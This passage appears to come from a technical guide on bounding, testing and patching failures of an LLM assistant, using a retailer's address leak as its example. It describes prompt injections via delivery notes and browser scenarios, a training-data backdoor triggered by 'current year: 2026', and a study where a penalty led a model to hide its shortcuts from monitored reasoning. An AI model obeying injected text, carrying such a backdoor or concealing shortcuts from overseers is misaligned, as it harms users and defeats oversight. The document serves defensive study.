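The proof has two cases. If y fails the test for a given prompt, the system never sends it. If y passes, the working model proposes it with probability at most 2^(kN) × G(y) on each of at most T tries, so the system sends it with probability at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so it holds for every prompt. With three tries, the limit for the tax tip is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

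The test also rejects some good replies. Emde and colleagues tried it on medical questions, with Llama 3 8B as the working model and a reference model about a fortieth of its size. Without the test, the working model scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. When they counted a question only if the correct written answer also passed the test, the score fell to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ on each off-topic reply in their collection, and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

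### How tiny bounds add up

The bound applies to one exact sequence of tokens, but an attacker will usually accept any version of a forbidden reply. A longer tax tip with 34 places where either of two words would do has 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, versions. If the bound on each version is 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds add up to about 1.7. No probability can be higher than 1, so this total doesn't limit the chance that the model gives some version of the tip.

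Adding up the formula over all forbidden replies of N tokens gives a limit on sending any of them:

2^(kN) × T × P(the reference model writes a forbidden reply of N tokens)

With k = 1 and 100 tokens, 2^(kN) is about 10³⁰. For the limit to be useful, the reference model would have to write such replies less than once in 10³⁰ attempts, which nobody could check by sampling. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the total, because there are too many forbidden replies to list and the set's boundary is hard to define. Instead, they report the largest bound among a finite collection of off-topic replies.

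The limit applies separately to each off-topic reply in a collection. Emde and colleagues suggest that a service with ten requests a second needs a limit of about 10⁻⁹ if it can tolerate one off-topic reply from such a collection per year. This is right for a collection of one reply, but if the collection contained 1,000, each at the limit, about 300 a year could get through.

The method would not stop the retailer's leak either. "Your parcel is going to 14 Elm Street" is on topic no matter who asks, and the reference model has no information about who asked. In a similar example from Emde and colleagues, "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns but a terrible one to a question about showers.

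### What code can rule out

The retailer can block the main route to a leak without knowing any of the model's probabilities. When a customer signs in, the search software can take the account number from the login and ignore any name or number the model supplies. The namesake's record then never reaches the model, so the model can't copy it into a reply, whatever the prompt or temperature. This guarantee doesn't need a confidence level because it depends on a small piece of ordinary code, which engineers can check much more thoroughly than a language model.

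Code can also restrict what the model writes. Before each draw, the software can set the probability of specific tokens to zero, which is called masking. Top-k and top-p remove the least likely tokens, but a mask can remove any token, however likely it is. Masking works well for enforcing a format, such as making the model choose one of four actions and take the order number from a list. It is much worse at excluding a meaning, because a model that can't write "14" can still write "fourteen".

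The software can wait for a person's approval before steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting an account. However, people who see too many requests may stop reading them carefully, and attackers can try to deceive them too.

David C advises developers to assume that a successful prompt injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the model can use. To limit the damage, he recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While reading a courier's delivery note, the retailer's assistant could then do only what the courier is allowed to do. David C thinks a language model may be wrong for the job if the business can't tolerate the remaining risk.

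### An agent that tracks its sources

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft with a similar rule. The software labels each piece of data with whether it came from a trusted source and who may read it. When the model combines several pieces, the result counts as untrusted if any piece did, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. Before the agent does anything consequential, such as sending an email, code checks the labels against a policy.

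With only these rules, one untrusted email could block every consequential action for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. If the main model needs a fact from the text, a second model with no tools reads the text and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An instruction hidden in the text might still change the answer from no to yes, but it can't pass a command to the main model.

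With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. With the policy checks off, some attacks succeeded against it, as they did against the other designs. Costa and colleagues also found, with the checks off, that hiding and revealing data made the agent 6.3% less useful than a basic one. That loss doesn't include tasks that a policy would block. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when it used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, because it could keep working after reading untrusted text.

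Those models are now old, but tighter permissions also reduced a newer model's performance only slightly. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports that a coding agent using GPT-5.6 Sol completed 82.5% of tasks normally and 79.3% under a strict security policy, a difference not much larger than the margin of error. The cost of running the agent rose by 24%. This comparison, too, leaves out tasks that the policy made impossible.

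Code checks can even make an agent more useful. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested a customer-service agent for a simulated airline. Its tools carried out any correctly written request, even one that the airline's policy forbade, such as cancelling an ineligible booking. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. The researchers added four checks that compared each proposed change with the database and the policy. If a check blocked a change, the agent could try something else. With these checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers didn't repeat that test.

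Their results also show why someone has to test the checks. One check blocked 161 actions, all correctly, and produced almost all of the improvement. Another was right only 5% of the times it blocked an action. If a check crashed, the software let the action go ahead. This avoids needless blocks, but it means the guarantee doesn't cover actions whose check crashed. The retailer should have its software refuse those actions instead.

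### Harm within the rules

A check enforces only the rules that somebody thought to write. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) let an agent that worked with files take an action only after a proof checker confirmed that the action met a list of written conditions. The checker blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted and no harmless ones, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The checker missed the other third because its conditions didn't cover them. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another system of fixed rules for agents, also warns that rules can give the same result every time and still be incomplete.

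The retailer's login rule has gaps of this kind. Someone who has stolen a customer's password can sign in as her and ask for her address. A customer's own orders may include a gift sent to a friend who is also a customer, so the search can return the friend's address without breaking the rule. A hidden instruction in a delivery note could make the assistant cancel the order the customer is asking about.

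The assistant can also cause harm without an attacker. It might cancel the wrong one of the customer's orders, or tell her that a cake is nut-free when it contains nuts. Both actions use permissions the assistant needs for its work. The retailer could require approval for every cancellation, but it can't have a person approve every sentence, so it still has to estimate p for these failures.

### Limiting the number of attempts

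When a failure remains possible, the retailer can still limit how often each person may try to cause it. Fingerprint and face recognition relies on such limits, because a sensor sometimes mistakes one person for another. In its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires a false-match rate of one in 10,000 or better. After five failed tries in a row, the system normally has to impose a delay or ask for another form of identification. The chance that a stranger gets in within five tries is then at most about

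1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵ = 0.05%

or one in 2,000. If the tries aren't independent, the chance still can't be higher than five times one in 10,000.

Suppose an attacker has a prompt that makes the retailer's assistant leak once in 10,000 replies. With a limit of five tries per account, one account gives the attacker the same 0.05% chance. But NIST also requires people to use a fingerprint or face together with a physical device, such as a registered phone. A thief therefore has to steal another phone to get five tries at another account, while the retailer's attacker may need only another email address. With 1,387 accounts, the attacker gets 6,935 tries, enough for an even chance of a leak. Those accounts would cost about $14 in total at one cent each, or about $7,000 if each one needs a $5 phone number.

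The retailer could make new accounts more expensive by requiring a purchase before the assistant answers questions. It could count tries by payment card or device as well as by account. Tries are harder to count here than on a fingerprint reader, which registers every mismatch, because an ordinary reply from the assistant doesn't show whether the customer was trying to cause a leak. Tool permissions help, because the software can refuse and log an attempt to open someone else's record. David C recommends responding to failed tool calls, since attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

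Limits on the number of tries also protect much less against a better attack. NIST's false-match rate applies to strangers who present their own finger or face, not to someone with a good copy of the owner's fingerprint. Similarly, an attacker who practises on another system until a prompt works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding within five tries.

A limit per person does nothing about accidental leaks, which can happen even if each customer asks only one question.

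## Repairing a failure and checking the repair

The retailer's search now takes the account number from the login, so the model never receives the record of another customer with the same name. Then a customer asks whether the present she sent to a friend has arrived. The friend, who is also a customer, has moved house and redirected the parcel. The search returns the order because it belongs to the person asking, and the assistant replies that the courier left the parcel at 14 Elm Street. This reveals the friend's new address without the friend's permission.

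The retailer needs a patch, which is any change meant to remove or reduce a known failure. Its engineers first reproduce the leak and estimate how often it happens. They then look for related prompts, choose a patch, retest the assistant and watch for the leak to return.

### Reproducing the leak

The engineers can't estimate p well from one leak in the logs. The prompt might leak half the time or once in a million replies. To find out, they send it many more times in new conversations, with the same model version, settings, instructions and search results. If it leaks 1% of the time, 300 samples have a 95% chance of producing at least one leak.

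Suppose that 2,000 samples produce 20 leaks. The estimated leak rate is then 1%, with a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.6% to 1.5%. At 1%, someone who repeats the prompt has an even chance of getting the address within 69 attempts.

The engineers should leave the original leak out of the count. They picked this prompt because it had leaked, so that reply was certain to be a failure. If they took ten more samples and found no leaks, including the original would give a rate of one in 11, which could be far too high.

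If even 3,000 samples produce no leaks, a clean test after the patch won't show that the patch worked, because the assistant passed the same test without it. The engineers should then check whether they have recreated the original conditions. The friend's record may have changed since, or an earlier message in the conversation may have mattered. If the conditions match and the engineers have the model's weights, they can try importance sampling.

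### Finding the related prompts

The customer's exact wording is only one way to cause this leak. The engineers can change one detail at a time (the question, the friend's name, the courier's note, whether the friend redirected the parcel) and sample each version. If the leaks stop whenever the friend didn't redirect the parcel, no matter how the customer asks, the redirection is probably the cause.

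In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) study an extreme case of the same problem. An attacker has tampered with a model's training data so that a secret phrase, such as "current year: 2026", makes the model comply with harmful requests. A user reports one harmful answer, but the developer doesn't know about the phrase. Gao and colleagues argue that retraining on the reported prompt alone often suppresses that answer, but the phrase still works in other requests.

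Their method measures how strongly each token in the prompt affects the probability of the harmful answer, then separates the tokens with strong effects from those with weak ones. It inserts the strong tokens into other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse those requests both with and without them. A penalty discourages changes to the model's answers to harmless prompts. Nobody planted the retailer's leak, and it may not depend on a few particular words, but the retailer's engineers can use the same idea by training on many different questions about redirected presents.

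They also need related prompts that the assistant should answer. The customer may ask where her own parcel is, which address she typed for the present, or whether the present arrived. A patch that made the assistant refuse all these questions would stop the leak but also deny customers information they should get.

### Choosing a patch

Ordinary code is the best place to start. The search can remove redirected addresses from gift orders before the model sees them. But couriers also type addresses into delivery notes in many ways, and the assistant needs those notes to answer questions. For addresses in the notes, the retailer might change the model's instructions, train it further, filter its replies or alter its internal activity.

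The easiest repair is to give the model a new instruction. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) compared an instruction with a learned prefix, a set of numbers that takes the place of 50 tokens at the start of the prompt. Training adjusts only these numbers, not the model's weights. It first gets the model to imitate a safer model's replies, then to prefer those replies to its own.

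The researchers used prompts known to provoke toxic replies, such as insults and threats. They sampled 25 replies to each prompt (one passage of the paper says five) and counted the prompt as a failure if any reply was toxic.

| Model | No patch | Added instruction | Learned prefix | Safer model it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
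| Aya 23 8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The instruction was just "Generate safe responses", so a more specific one might have worked better. The prefix had a much larger effect, but it made the text less fluent. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, rose by 25% to 79%.

These results also depend on the number of samples. If 12.5% of prompts fail within 25 samples, as many as 41% could fail within 100 (1 − 0.875⁴), though the share will be lower if some prompts are much riskier than others.

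Retraining changes the model's weights or adds new ones throughout the model. Arif and colleagues found that LoRA reduced Llama 2's toxicity score by 73% and the prefix reduced it by 69%, although the prefix had about 1/200 as many parameters to train. LoRA also increased the compute needed to run the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the prefix.

A later patch can partly undo an earlier one. In another test on Llama 2, 43% of prompts still produced a toxic reply after researchers added a prefix trained against toxicity. When they trained the same prefix further to reduce gender bias, the figure rose to 58%, even though they had mixed toxicity examples into the second round. When they instead averaged two separately trained prefixes, every prompt produced a toxic reply. The retailer should therefore rerun its tests for old leaks whenever it patches a new one.

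With the prefix trained only against gender bias, the model produced no toxic replies, but its text became far more repetitive. An engineer who counted only failures could miss this damage and conclude that the repair had worked.

A filter does not change the model but blocks some of its inputs or outputs. If a filter catches 95% of the leaks from a prompt that leaks 1% of the time, the customer sees a leak 0.05% of the time. A good filter is hard to build from only a few examples. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested what developers can do after seeing one successful jailbreak of each type. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each example for the developers to use in building defences. Without the variations, an added defensive prompt worked better than a trained filter or a list of text patterns. The variations made the defences more effective, including against jailbreaks unlike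 the examples.

The retailer's choice may depend on who runs the model. If another company hosts the model, the retailer can usually change the instructions and filter the replies, but it can't insert a learned prefix or alter the model's internal activity.

### What steering does to harmless prompts

Angell and colleagues made models fail more often by editing their internal activity to remove a direction associated with refusal. Activation steering can add the same kind of direction as a patch, so that the model refuses more.

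In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering can repair particular failures without damaging nearby behaviour. They collected 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak collections, removed duplicates and unsuitable prompts, and gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. An automated judge, WildGuard, picked out 6,380 harmful answers, and a language model ranked them by how much practical help they gave. People then read the top 200 answers for each model and chose 50, giving 400 verified failures in total.

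For each failure, another language model wrote 29 neighbouring prompts:

- Nineteen ask for the same harmful thing in different words, another language, or with altered spelling, punctuation or capitals.
- Five keep the structure of the original but ask for something harmless.
- Five use its most alarming words in a harmless question.

A good patch should make the model refuse the original and the nineteen harmful variants, and still answer the ten harmless prompts. The researchers tested four steering methods on four of the models. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

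| Patch | How it steers | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.28% |
| AST | Equally on every prompt | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.09% |
| CAST | Only when internal activity fits a pattern | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.21% |
| AdaSteer | More strongly when a prompt seems harmful | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.47% |
| AlphaSteer | By learned amounts meant to spare harmless prompts | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.78% |

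CAST raised the model's refusal rate on harmless neighbours by 26.3 percentage points. A developer who relied on MMLU would think CAST had no side effects, because that score fell by only 0.07 points. If the retailer's patch had the same effect, more than a quarter of customers asking ordinary questions about presents might get no answer.

On Mistral 7B, by contrast, AdaSteer lowered the harmless score by only 3.2 points but the MMLU score by 11.85. This may be partly because the harmless score counts any reply that isn't a refusal, including a wrong or garbled one. The retailer's reviewers should therefore check whether the answers to harmless prompts are still correct.

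The first row of the table shows that Llama refused about a third of the harmful variants before the researchers applied any patch, only because the wording had changed. Without that baseline, a tester would credit the patch with refusals it didn't cause.

Canesse and colleagues collected the original failures with greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) so that chance couldn't explain a failure. As a result, the study doesn't measure residual failure rates, the failure probabilities that remain under sampling after a patch. A model that refuses a prompt in this test might still comply once in 100 samples. The retailer's prompt probably wouldn't have qualified as a failure, because the assistant answers it correctly 99% of the time.

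### Retesting the original prompt

Suppose the retailer retrains the model, and the patched assistant leaks in none of 3,000 samples of the original prompt. If the leak rate were still 1%, the chance of this result would be about one in 12 trillion, so the patch has clearly helped.

By the rule of three, the residual failure rate is at most about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. An even chance of a leak therefore takes at least about 690 attempts, up from 69 before the patch. The true number may be much higher, but this test can't show that. To support a figure of 6,900, the retailer would need about 30,000 clean samples.

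The comparison between the two tests is also uncertain, because the original 1% was itself an estimate. If the patch divided the leak rate by r, the expected numbers of leaks in the 2,000 samples before the patch and the 3,000 after it would be in the ratio 2 to 3/r, so each leak would have a probability of 2r / (2r + 3) of coming from the first test. The probability that all 20 leaks would come from the first test, as they did, is 5% when r is about 9.3 and smaller when r is lower, so the patch made the leak at least nine times rarer, at 95% confidence.

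This calculation assumes that the engineers chose one patch before the final test. If they tested ten patches and kept the one with the fewest failures, its result might just be luck, so they should test it again on fresh samples.

### Spreading the samples over related prompts

Instead of sending one prompt 3,000 times, the engineers could send 30 related prompts 100 times each. This test covers more ways of causing the leak, but it supports weaker claims about most of them. If it also finds no leaks, these are the upper bounds at 95% confidence:

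| What the retailer wants to know | Samples | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate of the original prompt | 3,000 of that prompt | 0.10% |
| Average leak rate of the 30 prompts | 100 of each | 0.10% |
| Average leak rate of all prompts like these | 100 of each | 0.44% |
| Leak rate of the worst of the 30 prompts | 100 of each | 2.95% |

The third row treats the 30 prompts as a random sample from a larger group. It uses the earlier beta-binomial model, with the similarity within each prompt, ρ, set to 0.1. The bound would be 1.1% using the rougher design effect, and 9.5% if ρ were 1.

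An attacker cares most about the last row. Suppose the patch fixed 29 of the prompts and left one leaking 1% of the time. That prompt would have a 37% chance of passing its 100 samples, and an attacker who found it would need only 69 attempts for an even chance of a leak. To show that none of the 30 prompts leaks more than 0.1% of the time, the engineers would need 3,000 clean samples of each, or 90,000 in all.

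The retailer could send the original prompt 3,000 times and use smaller samples to look for related prompts that still leak often. A prompt that leaks 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of leaking at least once in 100 samples. With this approach, the retailer should claim the 0.1% bound only for the original prompt.

### Detecting a smaller improvement

A patch that cuts the leak rate from 1% to nearly zero is easy to recognise. It's much harder to tell whether a patch has halved it. The usual approximation for the number of samples of each version is

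n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after the patch. The 1.645 limits the chance of declaring a nonexistent improvement to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, n is about 3,700, so the retailer needs about 7,400 samples across the two versions. For a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, n is about 37,000.

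Suppose a patch cuts a system's leak rate from 1% to 0.5%. In 1,000 samples from each version, the old version would leak about ten times and the patched one about five. But the counts vary by chance, and in about 12% of such tests the patched version would leak at least as often as the old one. An engineer might then discard a patch that works.

### Removing the sign and leaving the fault

The engineers also must check that a patch reduces leaks and not just the judge's ability to detect them. If they penalize the model in training whenever the retailer's program finds another customer's address in a reply, the model may learn to write "the house opposite the church" instead. The program would then report fewer leaks even though replies still revealed where customers live.

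Google found an effect like this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

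A developer who counted only the mentions would have thought the training was working. To avoid this mistake, the retailer should use different judges for training and for the retest. Reviewers should also read a sample of replies that neither judge flagged, drawn from conversations in which the model's context included another customer's address. Leaks will be much more common there than in a random sample of traffic.

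### Watching for the leak to return

A new model version, a rewritten instruction or a change in the courier's notes could bring the leak back. Learned prefixes and steering directions are especially fragile because their values depend on the internal activity of one model.

Waiting for customers to find a returning leak would be slow. If 20 customers ask about a redirected present each day and the leak rate returns to 1%, it would take 15 days to reach a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. The engineers could instead run 300 samples every night and have the same chance of catching it by morning. They should also run the full retest before releasing any new version.

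A single leak in a nightly test doesn't prove that the patch has stopped working. If the residual failure rate is one in 10,000, which is consistent with the clean retest, testing 300 samples a night will produce a leak about once a month. After a leak, the engineers should take a few thousand more samples. At a rate of one in 10,000, 3,000 samples would usually contain no leaks, while at 1% they would contain about 30.

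### Can repairs use up the failures?

After fixing the leak about presents, the retailer may find another involving shared computers, and then one involving refunds. If there are only a limited number of kinds of leak, the retailer can hope to fix them all eventually.

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Architecture of Errors* that this is a realistic hope for a bounded use, meaning one with a fixed range of tasks, users, data formats, information sources, rules and standards over a fixed period. They cite a study of 83 models on 35 data sets that sorted the failures into 17 categories, a few of which accounted for most of the failures. In another study, two types of error made up 86.35% of 14 models' failures on a set of programming problems.

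They propose that the number of kinds found after T failures is at most

A + σ × ln T

where A and σ are constants for the particular use, up to the total number of kinds that exist. From published lists of errors, they estimate σ at about 1.85, with A set to zero. Finding ten kinds then takes at least 222 failures, and finding fifteen takes at least 3,300. If the retailer has four leaks a day, that is about eight weeks for ten kinds and more than two years for fifteen. It would take even longer if each repair made leaks rarer. The common kinds turn up early, so the first repairs do the most good.

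This argument depends heavily on how people define a kind of failure. One of the two programming errors, AssertionError, usually means only that the program gave a wrong answer, which can happen for many reasons. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that the published categories are a rough substitute for the real causes. They assume without proof that the list of kinds is finite for a bounded use, and they know of no study that has measured how quickly new kinds appear as failures accumulate. They also haven't tested the idea on agents or on long conversations that use tools, which are closer to the retailer's assistant.

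For open-ended use, they take the opposite view. If a system keeps meeting new kinds of failure that the existing repairs don't cover, no finite set of repairs can cover them all. This follows almost immediately from the assumption. It concerns how many kinds of failure there are rather than how often they occur, since infinitely many kinds could still have a tiny total probability.

The retailer's ordinary customers ask similar questions every day, so repairing the common kinds of leak may remove most of the risk to them. But an attacker can ask uncommon questions too, and will look for leaks the repairs have missed. The list can also go out of date when the retailer opens in a new country or adds a tool.

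### Bishop's model of fault fixing

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, calculates how many failures a finite list of faults can cause if engineers respond to each failure. Suppose that they remove the fault with probability p_fix after each failure, and that nobody uses the system until they have tried. The fault causes exactly one failure with probability p_fix, two with probability (1 − p_fix) × p_fix, and so on. The average is 1 / p_fix, so for N faults:

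expected number of failures ≤ N / p_fix

The failure rate doesn't appear in this formula. A fault that causes frequent failures will cause the same total number, on average, as one that causes rare failures, because engineers find and fix the first fault sooner.

Bishop applies this to an aircraft system with one dangerous fault, a failure rate of one per 10,000 hours and a p_fix of 0.1. If each failure has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident, the fault will cause an average of at most ten failures and 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet. If the aircraft keep flying during repairs that take three months, the limits roughly double, to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents. Averaged over five years of sales, that is 1.3 accidents per billion hours, compared with 100 per billion if nobody ever fixed the fault.

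He recognises that regulators don't currently accept this argument as proof of safety. The average covers the whole life of the fleet, so the first passengers could face a much higher risk. The model also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults and that a failed repair doesn't make the old one worse. This kind of assumption failed for Arif and colleagues' prefixes, where training against gender bias brought back some of the toxicity.

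Suppose one fault causes the retailer four leaks a day, a repair takes three days and half of all repairs succeed. Bishop's model gives a limit of 14 leaks, with two before a successful repair begins and 12 while engineers complete it. This assumes that every leak starts its own repair attempt. If the engineers make only one attempt at a time, the average is 26.

Someone also has to notice a leak before the fault can be repaired. Bishop's p_fix is the chance of diagnosing the fault multiplied by the chance of then repairing it correctly. If the retailer checks only 1% of its conversations and customers don't report leaks, p_fix can't be above 1%. The fault would then cause at least 100 leaks on average before it was removed.

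The model works best for repairs that remove a fault completely, such as making the search drop redirected addresses. Retraining may only make the leak rarer. If it cuts leaks from four a day to 0.4, the assistant will still leak about 14 times in 35 days and 146 times in a year, and the total will keep growing for as long as the retailer uses it.

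## Wording the assurance claim

Suppose the retailer finishes its repairs, checks 3,000 random customer conversations with the new version and finds no leaks. Its marketing team wants to announce that the assistant keeps customers' data safe. Its engineers want to report "0 in 3,000, upper bound 0.10%". Customers couldn't tell from the announcement what the retailer tested, and few people outside the engineering team would know what the 0.10% is a percentage of or whether it covers attackers.

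An assurance claim is a statement about a system's safety or reliability that other people will rely on, so it should include the facts they would otherwise guess wrongly. This template has a place for each:

> [Who is trying], with [number of attempts] under [operating conditions], will cause [failure] in at most [bound] of [trial units], at [confidence], according to [judge]. The system was tested on [date], and this claim is void after [changes].

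| Part | The retailer's entry | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Conveying an item from another customer's record without that person's permission | The assistant never opens the wrong record or gives a wrong address |
| Bound | 0.11%, or about 44 conversations a day | No leaks found means no leaks |
| Confidence | 95%, from no leaks in 3,000 | The retailer measured a rate of 0.11%, or the ceiling is certain |
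| Trial unit | Whole conversations, chosen at random | 0.11% is the rate per reply, or one customer's risk over a year |
| Attempts | One conversation per customer | Someone who keeps trying faces the same odds |
| Who is trying | Ordinary customers | The assistant resists deliberate attacks |
| Operating conditions | Release 14, with its listed model, instructions, search tool and filter | The figure belongs to the model wherever anyone uses it |
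| Judge | A program that caught 90% of planted leaks, and a reviewer who read every match | The test would have counted every leak |
| Date | 2–8 November 2026 | The test included the Christmas rush |
| Changes | Any new model, instructions, tool or filter, or a merger of customer lists | The claim survives the next update |

In full, the claim takes a few sentences:

> At 95% confidence, at most 0.11% of ordinary customers' conversations with release 14 of our assistant (about 44 a day) reveal something from another customer's record without permission. We checked 3,000 conversations, chosen at random from those of 2–8 November 2026, using a program that caught 90% of planted leaks and a reviewer who read every match. We make no claim about people who deliberately try to obtain records. This claim expires on 31 January 2027, or earlier if we change the model, its instructions, tools or filter,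 or merge another customer list into ours.

The bound is 0.11% instead of 0.10% because the program misses a tenth of planted leaks. It is a rate per conversation, so a customer who contacts the retailer ten times a year could face a risk of up to about 1.1% over the year, if her conversations are typical.

The claim needs an end date because customers can change what they ask even if the retailer changes nothing. If another company hosts the model, the retailer should also name the exact version and arrange to hear about updates, since an update could void the claim without the retailer knowing.

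### Matching the claim to the size of the test

Kaur lists five claims a developer might make after a clean test, with the number of independent trials each one needs:

| Claim | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below a stated upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The result shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
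| A system with this failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The result shifts the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The result shifts the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each column is for a failure rate that the developer wants to rule out. The rows about odds compare that rate with a rate half as high. The retailer's 3,000 conversations are just enough to support the third claim at 0.1%, but not the fourth.

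A developer can always state an upper bound, but it may be too high to be useful. For example, ten prompts without a failure give a bound of 26%. The third row gives the number of trials needed for a chosen bound, using the same calculation in reverse. For a rate of 0.001%, every claim except the first needs more than the 100,000 prompts that Kaur considers affordable.

She also proposes a reporting form with 22 fields, to be completed for each kind of harm. These matter most for checking a claim:

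- The trial unit, with trials and failures both counted in that unit.
- The number of outputs generated for each prompt.
- How similar the results for related prompts are, with a second bound that allows for it.
- How often the same attack succeeds against a system known to be unsafe, and against one known to be acceptable.
- How the test prompts differ from each kind of real use.
- The strongest claim in the table that the test supports.

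When a failure is too rare to test for, Kaur wants developers to declare that tests with no failures can't certify the system, and to name the other evidence they rely on. But her form has no fields for the judge's error rates, the date or the changes that would void the result, so the retailer would need to add them.

Most of the fields require only facts that a developer already has. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, dated 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials behind a rate of harm. None of the reports gave the information needed to judge how far the trials depended on each other. The card for Claude Opus 5 does better on the counts, since it reports the number of scenarios each attack broke and the total number of scenarios.

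### Three statements rewritten

A developer might test a model on AdvBench and report "no harmful outputs in 520 prompts". Many readers would take this to mean that the model doesn't produce harmful outputs. The result supports a weaker claim:

> At 95% confidence, the model gives a harmful answer to at most 0.57% of requests like those in AdvBench, with one answer per request.

That bound is about one request in 174. It depends on the judge missing nothing and on the prompts being an independent sample from some larger set of similar requests. Kaur points out that developers usually build benchmarks from a limited number of templates. If the 520 prompts came from 52 templates, ten from each, and results within a template had a similarity (ρ) of 0.1, the beta-binomial model would raise the bound to 0.82%.

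A second statement comes from the Opus 5 system card, where Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* turned this result into a headline, although the article itself explains that the zero depends on a set of safeguards called auto mode. Auto mode scans incoming data for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. With the test conditions restored, the result becomes:

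> With auto mode on, professional attackers who get ten attempts per scenario succeed in at most 2.3% of browser scenarios like the 129 in Anthropic's July 2026 test, at 95% confidence.

The 1,290 attempts shouldn't be counted as separate trials, which would lower the bound to 0.23%, because attempts on the same scenario are too similar. Anthropic also got no successes with extended thinking off, but those tests used the same 129 scenarios, so they don't double the sample.

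Using the word "like" requires a large assumption, because Anthropic chose the scenarios instead of drawing them at random. It also made sure that the model always saw the attack, so the 2.3% is a share of encounters with an attack, not of all browsing sessions. It is unclear from Anthropic's description whether the attackers developed their attacks against auto mode itself. Attackers who had studied it might do better.

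The zero is still good evidence, because the same attacks work on other systems. They broke 81 of the 129 scenarios for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards, which is the kind of comparison Kaur asks for. When Opus 4.8 had auto mode, they broke one. One failure in 129 gives an upper bound of 3.6% on the failure rate, so this test can't show that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 when both have auto mode. A business that built its own browser agent on Opus 5 without these safeguards would need the result from Anthropic's test without them, where attacks broke 11 of 129 scenarios and the upper bound is about 14%.

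The third statement is the retailer's own. After retraining the model on questions about redirected presents, an engineer closes the report with the words "The leak is fixed". The tests support this instead:

> Before the repair, the assistant revealed the friend's new address in 20 of 2,000 replies to this prompt, or 1%. Afterwards it did so in none of 3,000. At 95% confidence, the rate is now at most 0.10%.

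The retailer could add that the leak is at least nine times rarer, also at 95% confidence. Each statement comes from a procedure that can be wrong one time in twenty, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as one in ten. Both statements apply only to the prompt's original wording. If 20 customers a day asked that exact question, a rate of 0.10% would mean one leak every 50 days on average.

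The before-and-after counts matter because a percentage reduction alone does not show how much risk remains. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a training method reduces toxic outputs by 80%, which could mean a fall from 1% to 0.2% or from 50% to 10%.

### Numbers inside a safety case

Executives and regulators often need more than a single figure to decide whether to allow a system. A developer can give them a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose the top claim in the retailer's safety case is that fewer than 50 conversations a day will leak next month. The bound of 44 supports this claim only if next month's conversations resemble November's and the program catches real leaks as often as planted ones.

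Such a case involves two kinds of probability. The leak rate is part of the claim, and confidence is how strongly someone should believe the whole argument for that claim. The 95% in the retailer's bound describes how often the test procedure gives a bound that holds, so it is neither the leak rate nor confidence in the argument.

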